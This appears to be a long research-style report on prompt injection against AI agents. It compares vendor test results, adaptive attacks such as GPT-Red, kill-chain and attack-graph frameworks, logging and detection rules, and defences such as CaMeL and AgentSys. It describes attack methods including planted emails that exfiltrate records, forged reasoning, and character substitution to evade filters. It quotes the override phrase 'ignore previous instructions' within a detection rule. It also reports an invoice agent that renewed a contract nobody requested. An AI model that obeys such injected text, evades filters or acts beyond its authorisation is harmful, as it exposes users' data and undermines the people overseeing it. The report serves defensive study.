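OpenAI's GPT-5.6 comes in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. Two tests put them in opposite orders.

| Version | Indirect attacks in OpenAI's test, average success | Gray Swan's attacks, success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Sol looks the weakest in OpenAI's test and the strongest in Gray Swan's. The number of attempts explains why the second column is higher, but not why the order is reversed. The attacks and tasks also differed, and a model can resist some tricks better than others. The order changed even among three versions of one product, so comparing different companies' scores on different tests is even less reliable.

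Anthropic's card compares different companies' models on the same test, which is better evidence than comparing results from separate tests. It reports, for example, that attacks were ten times as likely to succeed within 15 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5. However, Anthropic ran the comparison and had a commercial interest in the result. It tested its own models without extra safeguards and the other companies' models through their public services, which may have included them. This difference should, if anything, have favoured the competitors.

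A low success rate can still matter if many agents read the same text. Suppose 10,000 agents read a hostile page and each has a 0.2% chance of following its instructions. The attacker will hijack 20 of them on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. Such an attack is a poor way to get into a particular company, but it can work for a thief who doesn't care whose data they steal.

### Defences that failed when attackers adapted

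Many developers once tested their defences on fixed collections of known attacks. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* how misleading this could be. They tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its content rules). The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

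The researchers then let the attacker study each defence and adjust to it. They used reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error which attacks earn a reward), automated search, mathematical optimisation and human testers. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The defences had stopped old attacks, but their developers hadn't tested them against an attacker who knew how they worked.

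These conditions favoured the attacker, who could make many attempts and, for some methods, needed access to the model's inner workings. The result therefore does not estimate how often a single hostile email will succeed, but it does show that near-zero success rates for fixed attacks are weak evidence of safety. Anthropic cites the paper to explain why it uses adaptive attackers such as Shade, though in the coding test Shade had adapted to older models, not to Opus 5.

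An outside firm's test of Claude Code had the same problem. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that none of the test's 720 runs produced a successful attack, but that Johann Rehberger then succeeded in roughly 60–80% of a small number of attempts with a newly designed attack. By the same 95% standard as before, 720 failures suggest a true rate below about 0.4%. That limit applies only to attacks like those tested, and Rehberger's was a different kind.

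Attackers can also adapt before they reach the real target. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to write prompt injections. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the model was given a description of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and practised on a close simulation of it. GPT-Red then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its aims, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order. A criminal would seldom have such a good copy of a company's private agent, but might have one of a popular commercial product.

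GPT-Red also outperformed human testers in an internal copy of a public attack competition, finding a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans. GPT-5.1 is now an old model, but the gap suggests that a system that holds up well against human testers can still have many weaknesses that an automated attacker could find.

### When more training attacks gave a weaker defence

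Developers also use successful attacks to train models to resist them. A larger collection of attacks does not necessarily give a stronger defence, according to a study by researchers from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology (described in Zorz, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, November 2026).

Researchers used two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to attack Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. They then trained two copies of the model, each on one tool's successful attacks, and tested both with three attacks that neither copy had seen.

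| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks in which the tool succeeded | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Hijacked tasks after training, worst of the three new attacks | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

The copy trained on the larger collection was therefore easier to hijack. A difference of eight tasks out of 40 could be chance, but the researchers found the same pattern in three of the four setups they tried. They chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the rates are much higher than they would be for ordinary tasks.

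The comparison is between two trained models, so it doesn't show that training on PISmith's attacks left the model worse off than no training at all. The collections also came from different tools, so their size may not explain the difference.

The researchers attribute the gap at least partly to repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it tends to repeat it. Both tools have checks meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant text. *AutoPI* (2026) also notes this behaviour and points out that most earlier injection tools aim for a high success rate and few queries, without making variety of technique an explicit goal. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist little besides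 that trick.

Their own system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and rewards the attack tool for finding new ones. It also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request before taking it. After this training, ready-made attacks on the public benchmark AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against two small models. Attackers that rewrote their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The trained Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62% before training, so it did not become safer by refusing to work.

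Training models on many attacks can also help, as OpenAI found with GPT-Red. OpenAI trained GPT-Red to break a varied group of defending models, which were trained at the same time and rewarded for resisting its attacks while still completing their tasks. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped earning rewards, which pushed GPT-Red towards new ones. An early version discovered an attack that forges the model's own reasoning, much like the one Ye and colleagues studied. Such attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained using GPT-Red's attacks.

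OpenAI's result and the university study are compatible if variety matters more than quantity, though neither experiment tested that directly. OpenAI's figure of 0.05% for direct attacks needs some caution because GPT-Red generated the attacks for both training and testing. OpenAI tested in new environments, but an attacker with a different style might do better.

### Demonstrations, attempts and confirmed harm

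Most of what the public knows about these attacks comes from demonstrations, such as EchoLeak, Agentjacking and AgentCorruption, in which researchers attack their own accounts or report a flaw before criminals are known to have used it. In June 2026, for example, the security company LayerX tricked several AI browsers, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, into leaking credentials (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). A successful demonstration proves that a path works on a real product, but the number of demonstrations mostly reflects how many researchers are looking for flaws.

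Demonstrations sometimes come close to real incidents. According to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), Aikido Security showed in December 2025 that instructions in a GitHub issue could make the agent in Google's Gemini CLI repository leak its access keys. Google fixed this within four days. Two months later, Khan disclosed a similar weakness at Cline, where someone published an unauthorised release.

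An attempt differs in that someone plants text for other people's agents. The scam page that Unit 42 found was an attempt, and so were the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft counted, although the companies behind the buttons mostly wanted customers, not data.

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026*, published in July, recorded a roughly fivefold rise in detected attempts at indirect prompt injection between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of all the prompts Check Point observed, according to SmarterArticles. Because this is a share, growth in the total number of prompts can't by itself explain how high it got. But the rise could partly come from a better detector or from new customers who receive more hostile text.

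A detection also doesn't mean that a model followed the text, or even that the text was hostile. If a detector flags 1% of all prompts but wrongly flags one in every 200 harmless ones, about half of its detections are false alarms. Check Point's actual error rate may be much lower, but a figure near 1% is hard to interpret without knowing that rate. Some of the remaining detections may come from security teams testing their own systems. Check Point also sells protection against these attacks, so it benefits if customers think the attacks are spreading.

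In *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Underhill (2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents through indirect prompt injection. People who build a tool presumably expect to use or sell it, so this is better evidence of intent than another laboratory demonstration. The report doesn't show that the tools work, and criminals who sell tools exaggerate what they can do.

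There is much less evidence of harm. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the Cline release began with a prompt injection, and the Salesloft Drift thieves apparently never needed the model. The 36 cases in the study behind *The Promptware Kill Chain* include academic research as well as real incidents, so 36 is not a count of victims.

### How intruders usually get in

Breach investigators have much better evidence on conventional entry than on entry through AI systems. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that attackers first got in through stolen or misused credentials in 22% of breaches and through software vulnerabilities in 20%. Mandiant, Google's incident response company, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that 33% of intrusions with a known starting point began with a software exploit, 16% with stolen credentials and 14% with a phishing email.

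The two companies investigate different victims and define their categories differently, so neither set of figures represents all organisations. Both sets mainly cover intrusions from 2024, when few companies had given agents access to their email or code, so they can't rule out a rise in prompt injection since then. But they do show how well older methods worked. Attackers have little reason to replace stolen passwords with prompt injections planted in emails, which are less reliable.

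Such figures could also miss prompt injection because of poor records. Mandiant couldn't determine how the intruder got in for about a third of its 2024 cases, and suggested that poor logging might be part of the reason. A hijacked agent is even harder to recognise, because its requests use a valid credential and many logs don't show which text prompted them. An investigator who finds data leaving through an employee's account may record the cause as a stolen password or a dishonest employee.

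Among the companies that publish figures, security vendors benefit if customers worry about prompt injection, while AI developers benefit if customers trust their agents. An organisation that has lost data may prefer not to explain how. These pressures don't necessarily cancel out, since detections can overstate the number of real attacks while investigations miss some of the successful ones.

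## Can existing frameworks and attack graphs describe these paths?

Investigators could compare incidents more easily if they used the same names for the same steps. For conventional intrusions, many use ATT&CK or a "kill chain", a list of the stages of an attack. The defence company Lockheed Martin published a well-known one in 2011. Brodt, Feldman, Schneier and Nassi propose a version for AI systems in *The Promptware Kill Chain*. They call prompts that behave like malware when a model reads them "promptware".

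### The promptware kill chain

The promptware chain has seven stages, and most share a name with a conventional stage. The last column below shows how many of the 36 cases that Brodt and colleagues reviewed include each stage, according to their case-by-case table.

| Stage | In a conventional intrusion | In the promptware kill chain | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker signs in or exploits a flaw | The attacker's text enters the context window | 36 |
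| Privilege escalation | The attacker gains more rights | The model does something that its training or instructions forbid | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The attacker studies the target before getting in | The text makes the model report what data and tools it has | 1 |
| Persistence | An account or hidden program remains | Text remains in memory, or in a source that the system will read again | 17 |
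| Command and control | A hidden program contacts the attacker's server | The model keeps fetching new instructions from the internet | 2 |
| Lateral movement | Stolen credentials or network flaws lead to other machines | The text, or the agent's permissions, reach other agents, applications or users | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker steals or destroys data, for example | The agent does something harmful that its tools allow | 36 |

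Reconnaissance comes after entry here because someone who plants text on a web page may not know which assistant will read it. The text can include instructions for the model to check which files and tools are available and choose the next step accordingly. This order differs from Lockheed Martin's chain, but less from ATT&CK, which already separates research before an intrusion ("reconnaissance") from exploration afterwards ("discovery"). Attackers also still do research in advance. Aim Labs, for example, had to work out which sites Copilot's security policy allowed. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that many attackers plan every step for a specific product, which may be why only one case includes the reconnaissance stage.

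### Is a jailbreak privilege escalation?

A shorter article with the same title compares jailbreaking a model to moving from a standard user account to an administrator's. The comparison works in one respect, because an attacker who overcomes a refusal gains a new ability if that refusal was all that stopped the agent from sending a file to a stranger.

A jailbreak adds no access rights. MITRE defines privilege escalation as gaining higher-level permissions, such as those of a local administrator account. If a support agent's credential can't open the salary files, the agent still can't open them after a jailbreak, because the file server's access check doesn't depend on the model's refusal. The stolen keys in AgentCorruption, by contrast, gave the attackers new rights over other agents.

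Many attacks don't need a jailbreak either. Brodt and colleagues concede that initial access may be enough if the attacker asks for something the model would normally do. Agentjacking worked this way, since running a suggested fix is part of a coding agent's job. Even the figure of 33 cases seems too high. For EchoLeak, the privilege escalation entry says that Copilot automatically mixed outside text with internal text, which was a serious weakness but didn't require the attacker to overcome a refusal.

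Other entries do describe an attacker getting past a real control, such as "approval bypass" for CurXecute, an attack on Cursor. It would be clearer to record separately whether an attacker overcame a refusal, avoided an approval or gained a new right, because a defender would have to fix each in a different place.

### How many stages the 36 cases reached

Brodt and colleagues count attacks with four or more stages to show that prompt injection has become a multi-stage attack. The count is at least 21 in their abstract, at least 15 in their introduction, and 22 in their summary table. Counting the individual cases also gives 22.

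| Period | Cases | Two or three stages | Four stages | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 36 | 14 | 13 | 9 |

The figure of 15 matches the last period alone. The figure of 21 may come from a passage that lists two five-stage attacks in 2024, while the table lists three. None of the 36 cases went beyond five stages.

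These totals depend heavily on how strictly one defines a stage. All 22 of the longer attacks include privilege escalation, and without it only nine would still reach four stages. One of the nine is Reprompt, an attack in which Microsoft Copilot kept fetching new prompts from the attacker's server. It did so only within one session, whereas Brodt and colleagues define persistence as lasting across sessions.

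The trend is also uncertain. The share of cases with at least four stages rose from seven of 12 in 2024 to 15 of 21 in the last period, but this difference could be due to chance. The researchers also chose prominent cases, and a new attack may need to be more elaborate than earlier ones to become prominent. Still, no case from 2023 included persistence or lateral movement, and it makes sense that both appeared once products gained memory and more tools.

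A longer attack chain isn't necessarily more harmful. In November 2024, someone persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to transfer its funds on the 482nd attempt, winning about $47,000 in cryptocurrency. That chain had three stages, while ZombAI, a researcher's demonstration on ChatGPT, had five.

The chain also leaves out much of what happens once an attack turns conventional. In two of the cases, an agent ran the attacker's code, which then connected the machine to the attacker's server. Brodt and colleagues don't count this connection as command and control because the attack no longer involved prompts. That fits their definition, but a defender who followed only the promptware stages would lose track of the intruder at that point.

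### How MITRE and OWASP divide the same ground

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue covers a wider range of attacks on AI, including the theft of models and the poisoning of training data. MITRE (2026) divides version 2026.07 into 16 tactics, 14 of which have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for example by practising on a similar model. ATLAS added lateral movement as a tactic only in late October 2025.

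The ATLAS catalogue is changing quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) announced monthly releases and more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one joint project. Several techniques involve agents. Zenity, which helped MITRE write them, distinguishes poisoning an agent's memory, which affects later chats, from poisoning a single chat thread, which may continue over several sessions. Changing a configuration file is a separate technique because it can affect every agent that shares the file.

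ATLAS also labels each technique by the evidence for it. MITRE calls a technique "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a realistic test, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. Each label applies to a single technique, so a path made of three "realized" techniques may never have occurred as a whole.

ATT&CK also covers some AI-related attacks. Its October 2026 release added AI-focused techniques, and an entry on invisible characters, reproduced by MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, mentions attackers using them to hide prompt injections in emails.

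OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, groups them by type of weakness instead of by the attacker's goal. Its 2025 top ten for applications built on language models includes prompt injection and "excessive agency", giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, matches this list to ATLAS. The table below uses part of that comparison and adds the promptware stages.

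| Attacker's step | Promptware kill chain | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP's 2025 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide instructions in an email | Initial access | Indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| Plant text in a searchable collection | Persistence | RAG poisoning | Data and model poisoning; vector and embedding weaknesses |
| Plant text in an agent's memory | Persistence | Context poisoning: memory | Prompt injection; data and model poisoning |
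| Misuse the agent's tools | Lateral movement or actions on objective | Tool invocation; command execution | Improper output handling; excessive agency |
| Spread instructions from agent to agent | Lateral movement | No single equivalent | Prompt injection; excessive agency |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the 2025 list has no separate category for agent memory or for communication between agents. OWASP's separate top ten for agentic applications, published in December 2025, includes categories for both, as well as for hijacking an agent's goal, misusing its tools and abusing its identity or privileges. Another OWASP document pairs agent risks with a scoring system so that an organisation can decide which to deal with first.

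These lists help people name an incident and check whether they have overlooked a type of attack. They don't show whether the steps connect in a particular organisation, which could have three of the weaknesses in unrelated systems with no path between them. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) went further in a study of OpenClaw. It matched attacks to ATLAS, then drew the order of the steps to find techniques that attackers depended on.

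### How an attack graph works

An attack graph shows those connections as arrows, called edges, between points, called nodes. In the simplest conventional graph, an edge means that control of one node gives control of another. For example, an employee's laptop might have an edge to a server because the laptop stores the server's password. A path is any chain of edges from something an outsider can control to something valuable.

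Software can build such a graph from facts and rules. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) describes how MulVAL, a widely used research tool, does this. A fact might be that a certain web server has a certain flaw. A rule states that if several conditions hold, another follows. For example, a user can change a file if the user owns it and its settings let the owner change it. MulVAL applies its rules to the facts, adds the conclusions as new facts, and repeats the process to find what an attacker could reach.

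MulVAL gives each condition its own node. Some older graphs instead use a node for every possible state of the whole network, which soon becomes unmanageable. With only 20 machines that an attacker either controls or doesn't, there are 2²⁰ possible states, or more than a million.

An attack graph can only contain the kinds of steps its rules describe. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (2022) identified 38 papers that extended MulVAL, but found that all the rules together covered less than a quarter of ATT&CK's techniques. So even for a conventional network, a graph that shows no attack path is only weak evidence of safety.

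Attack graphs for AI systems need more kinds of edges because an outsider can influence an agent without controlling it. The graph has to show who can write to a source, which agent reads it, what that agent may do, and where its output goes. ATAG adds facts of this kind to MulVAL by recording which agents receive a user's input, which tools they have, which of them exchange data with the internet, and whether agents communicate directly or through short-term or long-term memory.

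Gandhi and colleagues tested ATAG on a trip planner and an automatic email responder. They carried out attacks on both and produced graphs that contained those attacks. The results show that the method can represent such paths, but are weaker evidence that it would find paths its users hadn't thought of. Their database of weaknesses ties each entry to a particular version of a model, so someone has to keep testing new versions.

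### Finding and breaking a path

Suppose a firm's AI agent answers messages sent to its support address. The agent can look up any record in the customer database and send email. An outsider wants another customer's record.

| From | To | Meaning of the edge | In a graph of control alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Support inbox | Anyone can send a message to it | No |
| Support inbox | Agent | The agent reads every message | No |
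| Agent | Customer database | The agent's credential opens every record | Yes |
| Agent | Outgoing email | The agent can write to any address | Yes |
| Outgoing email | Outsider | The outsider can read what arrives | No |

A graph with only the two control edges has no path, because nothing connects the outsider to the agent. With all five edges, the outsider writes to the inbox, the agent reads the message and looks up the record, and the agent emails the record to the outsider. The path passes through the agent twice, once as instructions going in and once as data coming out. Two rules in MulVAL's notation are enough to find it, where ":-" means "is true if":

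```
influences(Outsider, Agent) :-
    canWrite(Outsider, Source), reads(Agent, Source).

mayObtain(Outsider, Data) :-
    influences(Outsider, Agent), canRead(Agent, Data),
    sendsTo(Agent, Place), canSee(Outsider, Place).
```

The second rule is close to Willison's lethal trifecta, written as a search over a particular firm's systems.

The firm can break the path by having its software confirm who sent each message and open only that customer's record. This removes the edge from the agent to everyone else's records. The outsider can still influence the agent, perhaps to make it promise a refund, but can't get another customer's data by this route. Letting the agent reply only to whoever wrote in would not break the path, because the person who wrote in is the outsider.

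The firm then has to search again, because there may be another route. For example, the agent might save a summary of each message in a shared folder. If a reporting agent with full access to the database reads that folder and sends emails, the outsider has a longer path to the same records.

Attack paths can also appear without any change to the agent. ForcedLeak, one of the 36 promptware cases, began with text submitted through a public web form, which Salesforce's Agentforce later read. Agentforce could send data only to approved web domains, but the registration of one had expired, so an attacker could buy that domain for $5 and read the data Agentforce sent there.

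### Five common routes

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe five reference paths and say these cover most observed attacks. They based the paths on a review of about 40 works, not on a representative sample of incidents. Most of the paths match attacks described in earlier sections.

| Reference path | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt to tool | The attacker writes to the agent, which misuses a tool | The opening step of AgentCorruption |
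| Outside content to tool | The agent reads planted text and then misuses a tool | Agentjacking; the support inbox |
| From one tool to another | One tool prepares something that another later uses | A code tool writes a file that a file reader later opens |
| Poisoned collection to answer | A search retrieves planted text, which changes the answer | PoisonedRAG |
| From agent to agent | One agent passes hostile text to others | Morris II |

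An attack path from one tool to another is hard to spot because each step can look harmless. If a code tool writes a file that another tool reads, the graph would need a node for that file, with one edge for writing and another for reading. A graph that connected the agent only to its tools would miss the link between the two tools.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also propose a measure called privilege-escalation distance. If *U* is the set of untrusted inputs and *Π* the set of privileged actions, then

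PED = min dist(*u*, *π*), for all *u* in *U* and *π* in *Π*

The distance is the smallest number of edges between anything an outsider can write to and any sensitive action the system can take. For the support firm, it is two, from the inbox to the agent and from the agent to the database. A larger distance is treated as a sign of more barriers.

Distance can mislead, though, because an extra step doesn't always make an attack harder. If the firm added an agent that forwarded each message unchanged, the distance would rise to three, but the attack would be just as easy. Distance also ignores how often each step works, unless someone gives the edges different weights. A path of two steps that each work 10% of the time succeeds 1% of the time, while a path of three steps that each work half the time succeeds 12.5% of the time. Distance alone would rank the two-step path as more dangerous. Success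 rates would rank the two correctly, but few organisations have measured them for their own agents, and the rates change with each new model.

### New malware or familiar access problems?

Brodt and colleagues argue that promptware is a distinct class of malware. They say comparing it to SQL injection understates the danger, because SQL injection mostly affects a database, whereas a prompt can use whatever the application is connected to. They think script injection, in which an attacker's code runs inside someone else's application, is a closer match, because promptware and script injection can both spread widely and end with the attacker running code on the machine. Like other malware, promptware can also stay in a system, copy itself and receive new commands.

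SpecterOps instead emphasizes what these attacks share with conventional ones. In *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths*, Van Tuyl (2026) reports mostly finding familiar mistakes when testing companies' AI systems. A company connects a chatbot to everything, gives it broad tokens and stops asking whether it needs them. The attacker then takes over an identity, finds out what it can reach and moves on, as in any other intrusion. Van Tuyl accepts that prompt injection is new and that testers now have to repeat each test because results vary, but thinks the outcome still depends on what the compromised identity can access.

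Van Tuyl's main example, the Salesloft Drift thefts, provides little evidence about attacks that work by influencing a model. SpecterOps sells attack-path software, so it also has a commercial reason to see the problem in terms of identity.

The promptware cases give both sides some support. Seventeen of the 36 used text to persist and 11 moved laterally, which is hard to describe as the theft of an identity. But only two had command and control that worked through prompts, and attackers who ran code could switch to ordinary malware.

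The support inbox example suggests that the two sides are partly answering different questions. Van Tuyl's approach explains how much the outsider could take, and limiting the agent's database access broke the path. But a map of identities and permissions alone would not have shown the path, because the path began with an email that anyone could send. Calling that email malware adds little for the firm, which still needs to know who can write to its agent and what the agent can do next.

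The practical advice also differs less than the labels do. Brodt and colleagues advise defenders to assume that hostile text will get in and to limit what can happen next, while Van Tuyl advises companies to map what each agent can reach across all their systems and to remove the access it doesn't need.

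## What can defenders see, and where can they break the path?

A map of an agent's access shows what an attacker could reach, but after an incident, defenders also need to find out what happened. Suppose the support agent that answers a firm's inbox has emailed one customer's record to another customer. The database log shows that the agent's account opened the record, and the mail log shows that the same account sent a message. Both entries look normal because they record a valid identity and a permitted action, and neither includes the email that led the agent to send the record.

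A valid credential doesn't show which actions someone authorised. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) illustrates this with an example that involves no attacker. An agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse, and renews it so that work can continue. The supplier and the amount are within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to sign a new contract. The payment log would look the same if the agent had renewed because of instructions in a hostile invoice.

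### The records an investigator needs

OpenAI describes three sources of evidence. A gateway, which sits between the agent and the services it uses, can record what the agent tried to do and with what authority. Monitoring software on the agent's machine can record the machine's state at the time. The harness, the software that assembles the context window and carries out tool calls, can often help explain why the agent acted. In the support case, an investigator would want these records:

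| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Who started the task, and which agent ran it | A message to the public inbox started it |
| Each retrieved source, with its sender and time | The outsider's email |
| Memory entries and tool descriptions in the context window | Whether the instruction came from an earlier session or a supplier instead |
| Every tool call, with its full arguments | Which record the agent opened and where it sent it |
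| Approvals and policy decisions | Which person or rule let the message go out |
| The result of each call | What the outsider received |
| An identifier shared with the ordinary logs | The matching database and mail entries |

Most of this follows OpenAI's minimum list, which includes "relevant context" but does not specify memory entries or tool descriptions. Earlier attacks used both, so an investigator who has only the user's prompt and the tool calls could miss the cause.

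Keeping all this text creates a second store of private emails and documents for someone to steal. OpenAI therefore recommends keeping references and details of decisions where possible, and removing sensitive content. But a reference to a web page is little use if the attacker has since changed the page. For an agent with powerful tools, a protected copy of the full text that the firm deletes after a few weeks may be worth the risk.

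### A detection rule and its false alarms

Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Runtime Prompt Targeting Credentials or Instance Metadata* is a rule for detecting attacks like AgentCorruption, in which a chat message made an agent hand over its cloud keys. Every ten minutes, the rule searches the prompts callers sent to AgentCore agents. It raises an alert if a prompt contains the metadata service's address, the name of an AWS key, or a phrase such as "ignore previous instructions" together with a word such as "password".

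The alert appears even if the agent refused, because the attempt shows that someone is targeting the agent. That gives defenders a chance to act before a reworded request succeeds. Elastic advises investigators to check whether one already has by reading the rest of the session, finding out what tools the agent has, and searching CloudTrail, AWS's record of account activity, for use of the agent's role from elsewhere. In AgentCorruption, Zenity's researchers would have left such a record in CloudTrail when they used the stolen keys on their own computer.

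Elastic warns that security tests and innocent discussion of AWS keys can set off the rule. The words "access key ID" alone are enough, so a customer who asks a support agent where to find one would trigger a high-severity alert. The rule can also miss attacks. A request for "your machine's metadata" matches none of its patterns. And because the rule checks only what the caller typed, it can't detect instructions in a web page or document that the agent fetches later.

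### Filtering text before the model reads it

Classifiers try to remove hostile text before it reaches the model. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSys*, compared ten existing defences with their own on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model. These are some of their results:

| Defence | Type | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack |
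|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.66% | 63.54% |
| ProtectAI | Classifier | 6.84% | 40.64% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 0.85% | 43.33% |
| CaMeL | Separate plan and data | 0% | 29.97% |
| AgentSys | Isolated working memory | 0.78% | 64.36% |
| Progent | Limited tool permissions | 7.17% | 63.42% |

PIGuard stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agent completed about a third fewer ordinary tasks. When an attack was present, the agent completed 16% of what users had asked for, compared with 48% without a defence. A classifier that mistakes a harmless email for an attack can withhold information the agent needs.

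A classifier called DataSentinel did much worse on another benchmark. Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, found that attacks on GPT-5.1 failed in only 22.2% of scenarios with DataSentinel, which raised alarms in 20.9% of harmless runs. They also cite earlier work in which attackers replaced letters with similar-looking digits. Commercial filters from Microsoft and Meta missed up to 100% of these texts, while the target model still read them correctly and complied.

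Classifiers can still stop careless attacks and alert defenders to attempts. But the email in EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifiers simply by being worded like a message to an employee, and attackers who adapt to the defenses have beaten many other filters.

### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps hostile text away from the model that decides what to do, instead of trying to recognise that text. If a user asks an agent to summarise some meeting notes and send them to a colleague, one model sees only the request and writes a short program to find the notes, summarise them and send the summary. A second model reads the notes and writes the summary but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a set of policies before each tool call.

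Instructions hidden in the notes can spoil the summary, but they can't add a step to the program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, which means the agent can take only paths already in the plan. Outside data can still influence which of those paths it takes, or change a value such as an email address. The policies are meant to catch changed values, for example by blocking private data from being sent to someone with no right to read it.

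According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL originally stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo and completed a comparable number of tasks. Later tests confirm its security but not its task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, almost the same share as Wen and colleagues found.

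CaMeL completes fewer tasks partly because it has to plan in advance. The planning model must write code to handle an email or a database record before seeing one, which is hard for a weak model, especially without a description of the format. On a benchmark of professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The results with GPT-4o-mini therefore probably overstate the drop for current models.

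However, Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies, and policies can make an agent less useful. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes tests with policy checks on and off. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. With them on, every attack failed, but the agent completed far fewer tasks.

The tests also showed that CaMeL can't separate the plan from the data when the user asks the agent to take its plan from the data. When a user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the planning model wrote a loop with an option for every tool. Text in the file could then trigger any of those tools, and the attack succeeded unless a policy stopped it.

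A different gap appears when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave an orchestrator, a database agent and a messaging agent each their own copy of CaMeL, then asked the orchestrator to send Julie a summary of some job applicants on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outsider. That instruction never reached the orchestrator's planning model. But the orchestrator's program put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and included the extra email in its plan.

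They proved that this weakness exists in any such hierarchy with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data, provided users can ask the agents to combine their tools freely. Their remedy splits each request between agents into instructions, which the planning model reads, and untrusted values, which are sent separately and hidden from that model. This resembles a parameterised database query, though the second model still reads instructions and data as one text.

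Across 949 attack cases for each of five models, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own copy, and never with the remedy. The remedy lowered performance on the professional tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points on average. The benchmark's attacks were not very demanding, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without help, so the proof is better evidence of the weakness than the 0.2% success rate.

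CaMeL is also harder to use when the agent operates a computer through its screen, because the planning model has to prepare for whatever might appear there. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for such agents contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo. Each extra branch is also a choice that an attacker might influence.

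### Keeping raw text out of working memory

An agent normally keeps every tool result in its context window until the task ends, so it rereads a hostile instruction before each new decision. Wen and colleagues tested undefended agents on tasks with four tool calls. Attacks in the first result succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 15.4% in the second and 0% in the fourth. An early instruction also has more steps left in which to take effect, so rereading may not explain the whole difference.

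The AgentSys defence gives each tool result to a temporary worker agent. Before receiving any of the result, the main agent specifies which fields it needs, such as a name and an email address. The worker reads the raw text and returns only those fields, and the main agent discards the rest. If the worker tries to call another tool that could change something, a separate model first checks the call against the user's request. Neither that model nor the main agent sees the raw text.

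The agent completed slightly more ordinary tasks with AgentSys than without it, perhaps because a shorter context is easier to work with. Isolation provided much of the protection. With isolation alone, 2.19% of attacks succeeded, compared with 8.62% with only the other checks. But isolation alone also lowered the task completion rate to 56%, and the other parts of AgentSys restored it.

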